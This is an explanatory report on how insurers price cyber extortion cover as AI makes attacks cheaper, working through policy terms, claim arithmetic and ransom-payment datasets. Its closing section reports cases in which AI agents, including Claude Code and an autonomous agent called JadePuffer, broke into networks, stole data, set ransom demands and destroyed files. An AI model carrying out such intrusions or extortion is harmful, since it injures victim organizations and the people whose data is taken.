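# Pricing AI-amplified extortion in the cyber insurance market

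## How cyber extortion insurance works

Cyber insurance pays a business for losses from attacks on its computer systems or failures of those systems. Most policies cover cyber extortion, a demand for money backed by locked systems, stolen data or a threatened attack. Ransomware, the best-known tool, is malicious software that encrypts a victim's systems so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Some gangs now skip encryption and only threaten to publish or sell stolen data, which is called data-theft extortion.

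An insurer normally sells this cover for a year and fixes the price on the first day. If a mid-sized distributor of machine parts asks for a quote in December 2026, the underwriter, who accepts risks and sets their terms for the insurer, has to estimate the extortion losses the distributor may suffer before December 2027. Meanwhile, AI tools are lowering the cost of an attack. Cyber extortion that these tools make faster, cheaper, more frequent or wider in reach is called AI-amplified extortion. The insurer usually cannot raise the premium before renewal, so the underwriter has to allow for attacks in autumn 2027 when setting the price.

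*Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era*, an annual report from the large reinsurer Swiss Re (reinsurers insure insurers), projects that world cyber premiums will come to about $16.4 billion in 2026. The US market came to about $9.46 billion in 2025, according to Hinton's trade press article *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study from the Bank for International Settlements and the international association of insurance supervisors, repeats an industry estimate that insurance covers about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. That share is uncertain because estimates of the total loss range from around $1 trillion to above $10 trillion a year. If insurers pay out about half of the premiums they collect, or some $8 billion, they cover 0.8% of losses on the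 lowest estimate and under 0.1% on the highest. Insurance covered 48% of losses from natural hazards in 2025, according to Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026).

Large companies buy most of the cover. Swiss Re estimates that 60–70% of them have it, compared with 10–20% of small and medium-sized firms. If AI makes small firms worth attacking, much of the extra loss will fall on companies with no insurance.

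### From break-in to claim

Suppose the distributor buys the policy and several criminals working together attack it in the spring. A core group writes the ransomware, runs the website where stolen files appear, and leases the kit to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and split the proceeds with the group. This arrangement is called ransomware-as-a-service. An affiliate can buy access to a network from an initial access broker, a criminal who specializes in breaking in. According to Munich Re, joining this industry takes less and less skill or capital.

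Attackers may break in without AI. Lauren Winchester, who leads cyber risk services at the insurer Travelers, says in Hinton's *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In* (2026) that vulnerable VPNs (software that staff use to connect from outside) and cheap access bought from brokers still work. Max Henderson, who heads incident response at the consultancy Kroll, gives AI more weight. In Hinton's *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says* (2026), he credits it with opening extortion to lone attackers, though Kroll sells help to victims. The security firm CrowdStrike, which Currat and colleagues cite, found that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes after breaking in to start spreading through a network.

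The affiliate copies the distributor's files, encrypts its servers and leaves a demand. This is called double extortion because the gang holds both the decryption key and the stolen data. Some groups also threaten to target the victim's customers, suppliers or staff. The distributor calls its insurer, which brings in specialists. A lawyer advises on whom the company must notify. A forensic firm works out how the intruders got in and what they took, and helps restore the systems. A negotiator stalls the gang and tries to lower the ransom.

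The distributor then decides whether to pay, normally with the insurer's consent. Many victims refuse. Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026) reports that just under 21% of clients paid in the 29 negotiations that the security firm GuidePoint handled in the third quarter of 2026. Some victims who pay never receive a working key, or see their data published anyway. Einhaus, a German insurer of mobile phones, reportedly paid a ransom after an attack in 2023 and still filed for insolvency in August 2025.

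Recovery takes longer than switching the servers back on. Claims Journal's *After a Cyberattack* (2026) describes a distributor much like this one, whose order system returns after several days while its stock records still need reconciling and its warehouse systems remain unreliable. Hinton's *Recovery Took Twice As Long As Planned. Nobody Priced For That* (2026) covers a survey by the data-security company Cohesity, in which companies that had suffered a serious attack took on average nearly twice as long to recover as they had planned.

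The claim comes last, and lost income is the hard part to measure. Accountants estimate what the business would have earned without the attack and compare that with what it did earn. Suppose the distributor would have sold $6 million of parts during the recovery but sold $2.5 million, a shortfall of $3.5 million. Customers who waited later buy $0.5 million of that. The remaining $3 million of sales would have required $1.8 million of stock and freight that the distributor never bought, so its business-interruption loss is $1.2 million.

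The table sets the distributor's costs against the parts of a typical policy, as Currat and colleagues describe them. The dollar figures are invented.

| Stage | Part of the policy | What the insurer pays for | Distributor's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Incident response | Forensic work, notices to customers, public relations | $0.4m |
| Demand | Cyber extortion | The ransom and the cost of responding to the demand | $1.5m |
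| Outage | Business interruption | Lost income and extra expense during restoration | $1.2m |
| Rebuilding | Data restoration | Restoring or replacing data and software | $0.5m |
| Aftermath | Liability to others | Legal defence, damages, and fines where the law allows | $1.0m |

The distributor's loss is $4.6 million, of which the insurer will pay $3 million. The policy has a sublimit, a lower cap for one kind of loss, of $500,000 for ransoms. This excludes $1 million of the ransom and leaves $3.6 million. The policyholder bears the first $250,000, called the retention, which reduces the claim to $3.35 million. The limit, the most the insurer pays, is $3 million, so the distributor bears the other $1.6 million of its loss. Business-interruption cover usually also has a waiting period at the start of the outage, during which the insurer pays nothing.

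The wording of a sublimit can matter more than its size. If the $500,000 cap applied to every loss from a ransomware attack, not just the ransom, the insurer would pay $500,000 and the distributor $4.1 million. Business interruption makes up about half of insured ransomware costs in Munich Re's data, so the price of extortion coverage depends largely on expected downtime. That could change if more gangs stop encrypting systems, since a victim whose systems still work loses less income and worries more about lawsuits.

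The policy may not cover every attack. If the criminals hit the distributor's cloud supplier instead, only contingent business-interruption cover would help, and insurers often limit it to suppliers named in the policy. Many policies also exclude state-backed attacks. Munich Re describes sophisticated criminals cooperating with state actors, which makes it hard to tell who was behind an attack, and the courts may not yet have tested the exclusion.

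### The terms behind a price

Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost of a claim. Multiplying the two gives the pure premium, the expected loss per policy per year. Among Chubb's customers with revenue of $1 billion or more, frequency fell from about 15 to about 10 claims per 100 policies in the latest year, while severity rose from about $2.2 million to about $4.4 million. The pure premium therefore rose by about a third, from about $330,000 to about $440,000. These figures cover all cyber claims, not only extortion.

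Individual claims vary widely around an average like $4.4 million. *2026 Breach Impact Study* (Hylender, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 70,000 US cyber claims for the telecoms company Verizon. Half of the claims from large enterprises exceeded about $283,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $22 million, according to Hinton's *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (2026). If claims were independent, an insurer with 100 such customers and ten claims a year would have no claim above $22 million in nearly four years out of five. If it set its price using only those years, it would charge too little.

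The loss ratio is claims costs divided by premium for the same policies. An insurer that charges $800,000 for a policy with expected claims of $440,000 expects a loss ratio of 55%, close to the US cyber market's 53% in 2025. The rest of the premium has to cover commissions, staff, reinsurance, profit and the money the insurer holds against a very bad year.

An insurer's bad years come mostly from accumulation, the build-up of policies that a single event could hit at once. For example, an insurer with 1,000 small customers who each pay $10,000 a year collects $10 million in premiums. If 100 of those customers use the same remote-access software, and criminals exploit a flaw in it to extort them all at a cost of $500,000 each, the insurer owes $50 million.

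Reinsurance, which is insurance bought by insurers, spreads such a loss. If the insurer passes 60% of its premiums and claims to a reinsurer, it owes only $20 million of the $50 million loss. But it also keeps only $4 million of its $10 million in premiums, so its loss is still five times its premium income. Currat and colleagues report that insurers passed on roughly 50–75% of cyber premiums worldwide between 2022 and 2024, and five reinsurers dominate that business.

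Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care, or accept higher costs, because someone else pays. The distributor might put off an expensive test of its backups, or pay a ransom to save two days of work, because the insurer pays most of the bill. Insurers use retentions and security requirements partly to counter this.

Silent cover is cover that a policy gives for a risk it neither names nor excludes. The standard example is NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 disguised as ransomware. About 85% of the insured losses fell under property policies that did not mention cyber attacks, so some property insurers paid for a risk they had never priced. Similarly, most cyber policies do not exclude AI-related losses, so insurers have already sold cover for AI-amplified extortion, whether or not they charged for it.

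### What a price needs, and how AI disturbs it

To price a policy from the frequency and severity of losses, insurers need past losses they can count, a future fairly similar to the past, losses that do not all happen at once, and buyers who do not cause their own losses. No kind of insurance meets these conditions perfectly. AI makes each of them somewhat harder to meet, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

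Extortion is easier to count than other cybercrime because the criminal announces it. Other attacks are getting harder to count. Hinton's *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range* (2026) cites figures from the industry association Bitkom showing that the share of German firms able to confirm a successful attack with certainty fell from 87% to 67% in a year. Bitkom's president blames stealthier intelligence services and the new options that AI gives to less capable attackers. Extortion insurers do struggle to count AI's share of extortion. In Hinton's *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026), the insurer Allianz says that most AI losses are recorded under other labels and that most insurers cannot yet track them. A claim filed as "ransomware" may not record whether a person or an AI agent carried out the attack.

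The condition most in doubt is that next year will resemble the last few. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026), written from the insurer Coalition, reports that overall claims frequency stayed fairly stable from 2022 through 2025, with a rise in attacks on company email at the end. But in October 2026, most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms surveyed by Reuters reported a sharp increase in breaches, many of them between 30% and 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026).

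These are counts of incidents, not claims, and several of the firms sell help to victims. Sophos and Huntress saw no rise, and Rapid7 said its severe cases had stayed level while minor ones climbed. The effect on a policy already in force depends heavily on how long the surge lasts. One month at double the usual rate adds about 8% to a year's claims, while twelve such months double the pure premium. An underwriter quoting in December has to choose a figure in that range from a few weeks of data.

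Many companies can suffer losses at once when they share a weakness, and AI is good at finding shared weaknesses. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, 99% of them still unpatched. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 271 with the model's help. In October European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on.

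The October surge also exposed victims' shared dependence on a limited number of incident responders. On 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had turned away from January to June, its chief executive told Reuters. A company that waits for help stays offline longer, so a jump in the frequency of attacks can also raise the severity of losses. At least one gang had a backlog too, and told a US firm that was ready to pay, "Please wait patiently. We will return when we have capacity."

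There is less evidence on how buyers themselves affect the risk. Companies that adopt AI quickly give attackers more to target, as Swiss Re notes, and they make that choice after the insurer has set the price. AI might also strengthen the effect of insurance on ransom demands. Woods writes that AI can increasingly search a hacked inbox for valuable information automatically, and an insurance policy showing a $3 million limit would be valuable to an extortionist. Insurers usually respond by rewarding careful buyers, but insurers and other experts told Currat and colleagues that policyholders get no reward for improving their security beyond a certain standard.

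## Measuring attacks and ransom payments

To quote for the distributor, the underwriter needs to know how often criminals extort similar companies, how many of those victims pay, and how much. Nobody keeps a complete register, because many victims stay silent and the law requires only some to report attacks. Gangs also exaggerate. Analysts work from partial records: payments visible on blockchains, bank reports, the case files of firms that negotiate with gangs, the gangs' own websites, company surveys, and insurers' claims.

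These records differ widely. The payment rate, the share of extortion victims in a given sample who pay, was 14% at one insurer in 2025 and 48% in a survey in early 2026. Much of that gap comes from differences in who counts as a victim.

### Payments traced on blockchains

Ransomware gangs usually ask for bitcoin, and the public ledger of bitcoin transfers shows addresses instead of names. Chainalysis, which analyses such ledgers, works out which addresses belong to the gangs and adds up the money they receive. Its report *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) puts payments in 2025 at about $820 million, 8% below the $892 million for 2024.

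That fall comes from comparing the first estimate for 2025 with a revised estimate for 2024. Chainalysis first estimated 2024 payments at $813 million, then raised the figure by 10% over the following year as it linked more payments to gangs. It expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million for the same reason. Comparing the first estimates for both years gives a rise of about 1%.

Actuaries have the same problem with their own data. The claims total for a recent year looks low because some claims have yet to arrive, so actuaries scale it up by the growth that earlier years showed at the same age. The same method puts 2025 payments at $820 million × 892/813, or about $900 million. The growth varies from year to year, though. Chainalysis raised its 2022 total by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, and a similar increase would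 take 2025 to just over $1 billion. If Chainalysis keeps to its usual timetable, it will revise the 2025 figure early in 2027, after the underwriter has quoted.

Even a revised total is probably too low. According to Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, blockchain analysts publish only what they can prove with more than 99% accuracy, so they leave out addresses they suspect but can't confirm. Payments in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who is paying whom, are also hard to trace.

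FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, instead counts payments using the reports that banks and other financial firms file on suspicious transactions. Monero made up only 2% of the ransom transactions in those reports, so its effect on the totals is probably small. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) reports 1,476 incidents and about $734 million of payments in 2024. That is 82% of Chainalysis's worldwide total, yet US organizations made up only 42% of the victims that gangs named in the third quarter of 2026, according to GuidePoint. American victims may pay more each. FinCEN's total may also be too high, since it includes attempted payments and can include transfers between accounts, and Chainalysis's may be too low.

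The gap is much wider for the median payment. FinCEN's median for 2024 was $155,257, while Chainalysis's was $12,738, about a twelfth as much. This is probably because Chainalysis can count every payment to a known address, however small, while a bank may never notice a shop owner buying $5,000 of bitcoin. FinCEN's median is probably more relevant to an insurer of mid-sized companies.

Chainalysis's median payment then jumped to $59,556 in 2025, and observers disagree about the reason. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* links the jump to gangs focusing on larger victims. Corsin Camichel, who founded the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that gangs are turning to small and medium-sized firms.

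Blockchain data can also give early warning. Chainalysis found that in 2025, ransom payments and new victims on leak sites tended to rise in the 30 days or so after initial access brokers received unusually large sums. The signal is noisy because brokers also buy from each other. A month's notice is of little use in pricing a twelve-month policy, but it could help an insurer decide when to warn its customers.

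### Case files of negotiation firms

Coveware, which the software company Veeam owns, negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims. It knows which clients refused to pay and what the others paid, so its payment rate and average payment describe the same set of companies. That set includes only companies that hired Coveware, and the firm warns in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) that its data are "not a representative market sample".

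In the second quarter of 2026, the average ransom that Coveware's clients paid rose 176% to $1,880,612, while the median halved to $150,000, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*. In the third quarter, the average fell 45% to $1,025,278 and the median rose 167% to $400,000, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The payment rate rose only slightly, from a record low of 19% to roughly 20%.

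Coveware attributes the second-quarter jump to a few very large payments, many from law firms whose clients' files the Silent Ransom Group had stolen by posing as IT staff, sometimes in person. Coveware's percentages for that quarter's industries and company sizes (17.2%, 14.1%, 35.4% and so on) all match whole numbers of cases out of 99, so the sample was probably 99 cases, of which about 19 ended in payment. Nineteen payments averaging $1.88 million come to $35.7 million. Since the median was $150,000, ten of the payments were no larger than that and totaled at most $1.5 million. The other nine victims therefore paid at least $34 million, about 96% of the money.

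GuidePoint's sample for the third quarter is smaller still. Six of its 29 clients paid, an average of $321,000 each, which is compatible with a true payment rate of about 10% to 38%. A year earlier, half of its 18 clients had paid, which is compatible with a rate of 29% to 71%, so some of the apparent fall may be due to chance. GuidePoint also told Hinton that its cases lean towards severe attacks and that many of its clients have cyber insurance.

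Two firms can report the same payment rate for a year but opposite trends. The response firm S-RM found that 24% of victims paid in 2025, up from 14% in 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Coveware's quarterly rates also average 24% for 2025, but that is down from an average of 30% for 2024. Arete, a response firm whose customers include insurers and law firms, also saw its clients pay less often through 2025, while the median payment rose every quarter (Arete, 2025).

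Some of this disagreement probably reflects which gangs happened to attack each firm's clients. In August 2025, the Akira gang was behind more than half of Arete's cases. Akira attacks many mid-sized companies, generally demands less than other gangs, and gets paid more often than average, according to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025). A month of mostly Akira cases would raise a firm's payment rate and lower its average payment even if victims behaved as before.

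Payments also depend on the kind of data stolen. GuidePoint puts payments to ShinyHunters, a gang that steals data without encrypting it, at about $600,000 per victim in 2026. Another gang, Clop, exploited an engineering program called Windchill and then named roughly 71 companies, but GuidePoint has confirmed no payments from them. Clop took mostly product specifications, which put less regulatory pressure on a victim than customers' personal data does.

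An analyst can estimate how much a change in the mix of attacks affected the payment rate by holding the mix constant. Coveware's payment rate fell from 23% in the first quarter of 2026 to 19% in the second. Over the same period, the share of its cases that reached encryption or disruption fell from 58% to 42%, and victims who lost only data paid 15% of the time. If victims paid at that 15% rate in all the second-quarter cases without encryption or disruption, which were 58% of the total, victims in the other cases must have paid about 25% of the time. Applying those two rates to the first quarter's mix gives an overall rate of 20.5%. On these rough assumptions, the change in the mix of attacks explains about 1.5 points of the four-point fall, and victims' greater reluctance to pay, or chance, explains the rest.

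### Victims named on leak sites

Several companies track the leak sites where gangs name their victims. Their counts come out quickly, cover the whole world and are free to read. All three trackers below recorded their highest quarterly count in July to September 2026.

| Tracker | Victims, Q2 2026 | Victims, Q3 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | 2,139 | 2,830 | 32% |
| GuidePoint | 2,279 | 2,760 | 21% |
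| Comparitech | about 2,070 | 2,627 | 27% |

Check Point's figures come from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) and Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). GuidePoint's earlier count comes from GuidePoint Security's *Ransomware Insights from Q2 2026* (2026), and Comparitech's figures come from Coker's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). GuidePoint found 140 more victims than Check Point in the second quarter and 70 fewer in the third, so an underwriter could put growth for the same three months at 21% or 32%, depending on the tracker.

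The posts are criminals' claims. By early October, victims had confirmed only 247 (about 9%) of the 2,627 attacks Comparitech counted. The rest are not necessarily false, because many confirmations come months or even years after the attack, according to Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup*. But gangs do pad their lists. Arete told Chainalysis that several groups reposted old victims in 2025 or copied names from rivals' sites. In July 2026 a gang called DeadLock published most of its victims in a single batch, apparently of older attacks.

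One break-in can also produce several entries. The Gentlemen, one of the two busiest gangs, attacked a South African technology company, MIP Holdings, in June and later began listing MIP's clients as well. To count attacks, an analyst should remove reposts, assign old cases to the quarter when they happened, and count a supplier and its clients as one attack. An insurer that covers several of those clients may want to count them separately, since each could make a claim.

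Most victims who pay are missing from leak sites. Gangs often remove their names after payment, and others pay before they are listed. In the third quarter, leaked chat logs from the Silent Ransom Group showed that several victims had paid to keep their attacks secret. If one victim in five pays and none of them is listed, Check Point's 2,830 names represent about 3,540 victims in total.

For the same reason, a falling payment rate raises leak-site counts even when gangs attack no more often. Coveware's payment rate was 23% in the third quarter of 2025 and about 20% a year later. By that measure, the share of victims who refuse rose from 77% to about 80%, which would raise the counts by about 4%. Comparitech's count actually rose 61% over the year and GuidePoint's rose 75%, so the higher refusal rate explains very little of the increase.

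### Surveys and insurers' claims

A survey can reach victims who never called a negotiator or an insurer. The largest recent one is Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), for which the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 2,158 organizations that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. The organizations had 100 to 5,000 employees and came from 17 countries. Attackers had encrypted data at 1,214 of them, and 48% of those paid. Among the 530 that gave an amount, the median payment was $769,000.

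Sophos's numbers depend on what people remember and on who agrees to answer. Its definition of an attack is also broad, and in 41% of cases the victim stopped the attack before any encryption. Sophos asked 5,000 respondents whether ransomware had hit their organization, so 2,158 victims would be 43% of them. Chubb's largest customers make only about 10 claims of all kinds per 100 policies a year. An underwriter who used the 43% as a claims frequency would charge several times too much.

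The survey's median payment is also higher than its median demand of $698,000, although the typical payer paid 90% of what the gang asked for. The payment figure covers only organizations that paid, and they probably faced larger demands. The demand figure covers all organizations whose data the gang encrypted, excluding demands of $40 million or more. Sophos's breakdown by revenue is more useful to the distributor's underwriter. The median payment was $50,000 for organizations with revenue under $50 million and $305,000 for those between $50 million and $250 million.

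Insurers' records, unlike the other sources, include a count of the companies that could have made a claim. Dividing ransomware claims by policies therefore gives a frequency, which leak sites and negotiation firms cannot supply. The insurer Coalition, for example, has more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, according to Coalition (2026). Insurers' records leave out uninsured companies, rejected applicants, and attacks too small to be worth a claim.

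In 2025, 86% of Coalition's policyholders that suffered a ransomware attack refused to pay, according to its *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). None of those in Britain paid, according to its *UK 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). Coalition's customers may be better prepared than most companies because it gives them security tools and access to negotiators. Coalition also has a commercial reason to publicize a high refusal rate.

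Other insurance data also show that payments have fallen from their peak. The average ransom paid by customers of Cowbell, another cyber insurance provider, fell by about 44% between 2022 and 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026). NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study*, which pools claims from many insurers, finds that small and medium-sized companies paid an average of $1.0 million in 2024, down from $1.8 million in 2021. Gangs demanded an average of $3.1 million from these companies in 2024, so using demands in place of payments would overstate the cost threefold.

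### Why payment rates run from 14% to 48%

The table puts the published rates side by side with the group that each one describes.

| Source | Who counts as a victim | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition, 2025 | Policyholders that suffered a ransomware attack | 14% |
| Coveware by Veeam, Q2 2026 | Clients that lost data without encryption | 15% |
| Coveware by Veeam, Q2 2026 | All clients | 19% |
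| GuidePoint, Q3 2026 | Clients in 29 negotiations | 21% |
| S-RM, 2025 | Victims in the firm's own cases | 24% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Probably the victims that gangs claimed | 28% |
| Sophos, early 2026 | Surveyed organizations with encrypted data | 48% |

The Sophos rate is the easiest to convert. If 48% of 1,214 organizations paid, there were about 583 payers. That is 27% of the 2,158 organizations that suffered an attack, or slightly more if others paid without losing access to their data.

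Chainalysis's 28% is harder to interpret. The company attributes the low rate to a surge in the number of victims that gangs claim, which suggests that it divides payments by that number. But the gangs' lists mostly leave out victims who paid. If there were 28 payments for every 100 listed victims, and none of the payers was listed, then 28 of 128 victims paid, or 22%.

After these conversions, the rates for all victims range from 14% to 27%. The remaining spread partly reflects real differences between organizations. In the Sophos survey, 32% of retailers with encrypted data paid, compared with 72% of state and local governments. The underwriter might start nearer to 14% for a distributor with tested backups, and nearer to 27% or above for one without them.

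### From payment rate to expected ransom

Underwriters need the expected ransom per case, which is the payment rate multiplied by the average payment. Coveware's third-quarter figures give 20% × $1.03 million, or roughly $205,000. GuidePoint's 29 cases included six payments averaging $321,000, or roughly $66,000 per case. The payment rates are almost identical, so nearly all of the difference comes from the size of the payments.

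A single victim could account for that difference. If one of the 23 GuidePoint clients that refused had paid $5 million, the expected ransom in GuidePoint's sample would have been $239,000, more than Coveware's. Analysts should check how many payments an average is based on and recalculate it without the largest.

Using the median by mistake can cause a larger error. Coveware's third-quarter median of $400,000 gives an expected ransom of $80,000, about 60% too low. In the second quarter, the same mistake gives $28,500 when the correct figure is $357,000. The expected ransom fell by 43% between the two quarters, but an analyst using medians would report that it had nearly tripled. The average works because multiplying it by the number of payments gives the total victims paid. The median ignores the size of the largest payments, and in the second quarter nine payments made up nearly all the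 money paid.

The average can mislead an insurer too, because the insurer does not pay all of a very large ransom. Suppose every policy had the distributor's $500,000 sublimit. Of Coveware's 19 second-quarter payments, the ten smaller ones would cost the insurer at most $1.5 million and the nine larger ones at most $4.5 million. Averaged over the 99 cases, that is at most $61,000 per case, a sixth of the uncapped figure. The cap could only lower GuidePoint's expected ransom of $66,000.

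Sophos publishes the distribution of payments, which allows a direct estimate. In its survey, 58% of payers paid $500,000 or more, and another 15% paid between $100,000 and $500,000. Counting every payment of $500,000 or more as $500,000, and the rest at the middle of their bands, gives an average of about $346,000 per payer. At the converted payment rate of 27%, the insurer's expected cost is about $93,000 per case, before the retention. The estimates therefore range from about $60,000 to $93,000 with the sublimit, compared with $66,000 to $357,000 without it. A sublimit lowers the insurer's ransom costs and makes them easier to predict.

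### Choosing a dataset

An analyst can also check whether these figures are consistent by multiplying them. If about 3,540 companies suffered extortion in the third quarter and 20% of them paid Coveware's average, gangs would have received about $725 million in three months. Chainalysis found $820 million for all of 2025. With GuidePoint's average, the quarter's total is $227 million, close to a quarter of the $900 million that Chainalysis expects for 2025 after revisions. Chainalysis undercounts, and 2026 may be a more expensive year, but the Coveware-based total is about three times Chainalysis's quarterly rate, which suggests that Coveware's clients pay far more than ordinary victims. Their average would suit an insurer of law firms and large companies better than an insurer of machine-parts distributors.

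| Question | Dataset to start from | Check to run first |
|---|---|---|
| Are gangs attacking more companies? | Leak sites, from several trackers | Remove reposts and old batches |
| How many policyholders will make a claim? | Insurers' claims | Match company size and security |
| What share of victims pay? | Negotiation cases and claims | Hold the mix of attacks constant |
| How much will a ransom cost the insurer? | Negotiation cases and surveys that show the spread of payments | Apply the sublimit, then drop the largest payment |
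| How much do gangs earn in total? | Blockchain tracing | Compare first estimates with first estimates |

AI could make it more important to check the mix of victim sizes. GuidePoint expects AI agents to bring more attacks on organizations once too small to be worth a criminal's time. Small firms pay smaller ransoms, so if many of them joined the list of victims, the average ransom would fall even as the total that gangs collected rose. An insurer that watched only the average might conclude that extortion was becoming cheaper. It would do better to track claims and payments separately for each size of company.

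The third-quarter figures do not cover the surge that security firms reported in October. It will appear first on leak sites, because gangs post victims' names within weeks, but a longer list of names will not show whether more victims paid or whether payments grew. Coveware published its third-quarter payment figures on 28 October, so its fourth-quarter figures will probably appear in late January 2027, after the distributor's policy has taken effect.

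## Estimating how much AI adds

Criminals were already using AI in 2025 and 2026, so the past claims and payments that the underwriter starts from include some of its effect. The price only has to allow for what AI adds beyond that during the policy year. If AI made extortion claims 10% higher than they would otherwise have been in the years the data cover, and will make them 25% higher in 2027, the right adjustment is 1.25 ÷ 1.10, an increase of about 14%. Adding the full 25% would charge the distributor twice for part of AI's effect.

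Nobody can observe either percentage, because there is no 2026 without AI to compare against. An underwriter can still work out which parts of the price AI should change, then check whether the incidents of 2026 changed in that way.

### Which pricing inputs AI moves

| What AI may bring | Input it moves | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts by each attacker | Frequency | Up |
| More attackers | Frequency | Up |
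| Small targets that are worth attacking | Frequency among small firms | Up, while the average claim gets smaller |
| Faster attacks | Frequency and severity | Up, because victims stop fewer attacks early |
| More convincing impersonation | Frequency, above all of email fraud | Up |
| Better use of stolen data | Severity | Up, through more and larger ransoms |

The number of successful attacks is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the share of attempts that succeed, so AI's effects on these three factors multiply. If AI brought in 10% more attackers and each made 30% more attempts, successful attacks would rise 43%. If defenders also used AI and cut the success rate by a fifth, the rise would be only 14%.

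Attempts per attacker may grow more slowly than the technology improves, because AI speeds up only part of the job. Suppose a gang spends 60 hours breaking into each victim and stealing its files, then 40 hours negotiating and laundering the money. If AI cuts the 60 hours to 10, the gang can handle twice as many victims, not six times as many. Max Henderson of Kroll told Hinton that laundering is still hard, and the gang that asked a paying victim to wait in October was evidently short of time for some part of the job.

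Cheaper attacks also make smaller firms worth attacking. A gang that expects $10,000 on average from a small firm won't attack it if the labour costs $15,000, but will if the labour costs $5,000. An insurer of small firms could therefore see its claims jump while an insurer of large firms sees little change.

Attackers' speed matters because many victims catch them in time. In the Sophos survey, 41% of attacked organizations stopped the attack before any data was encrypted. If faster attacks cut that share to 30%, the number of victims with encrypted data would rise by about 19%, even if the number of break-ins stayed the same.

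Impersonation mostly leads to fraud claims rather than extortion claims. Woods describes an employee who joined a video call with a deepfake of a chief executive and then sent $190,000 to criminals. Nobody made a threat, so an insurer would normally treat the loss as fraud, and an underwriter who added it to the extortion data would overstate the extortion price. But extortionists also use fake messages to get into networks. Email remains the fastest and cheapest way in, according to Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026).

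Software that can read a victim's stolen accounts and estimate what it can afford is valuable to an extortionist, because a gang gets nothing if it demands too much and forgoes money if it demands too little. Theft can also stop a business whose computers still work, because customers and partners increasingly refuse to deal with a breached company until someone certifies that it is safe. Henderson calls these requests for certification a leading cause of business interruption among Kroll's clients. If AI moves gangs further towards theft without encryption, insurers may save less on downtime than they expect.

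### Attacks in which AI took part

The clearest evidence comes from the AI companies, because they can read what criminals type into their models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort victims. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code helped the criminal break in, sorted the stolen files, used victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

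Anthropic gives no figure for payments. If 15% of the 17 victims paid, the same share as among Coveware's data-theft clients, and each paid the midpoint of that range, the criminal would have made about $730,000 in the month. This is only an illustration, but it explains why someone without a gang might try extortion. A $500,000 sublimit would cover nearly all of these demands in full, so it would do little to limit an insurer's losses from such campaigns.

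A year later the same approach had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them run by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters. One suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

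Anthropic says these cases are not typical misuse, and it sees only its own users. Henderson says attackers in the AI-run cases he has seen use underground models with no restrictions, whose makers are unlikely to publish reports. The criminals in the extortion cases used Anthropic models less capable than its Fable and Mythos models, so attacks with the strongest AI may look different.

In July 2026 the cloud security firm Sysdig reported what it called the first ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent, which it named JadePuffer. According to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026), the agent scouted the target, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data. *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) reports that it also lost the data it had encrypted. When a ransom can't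 recover the data, the insurer avoids that payment but pays more for restoration and downtime.

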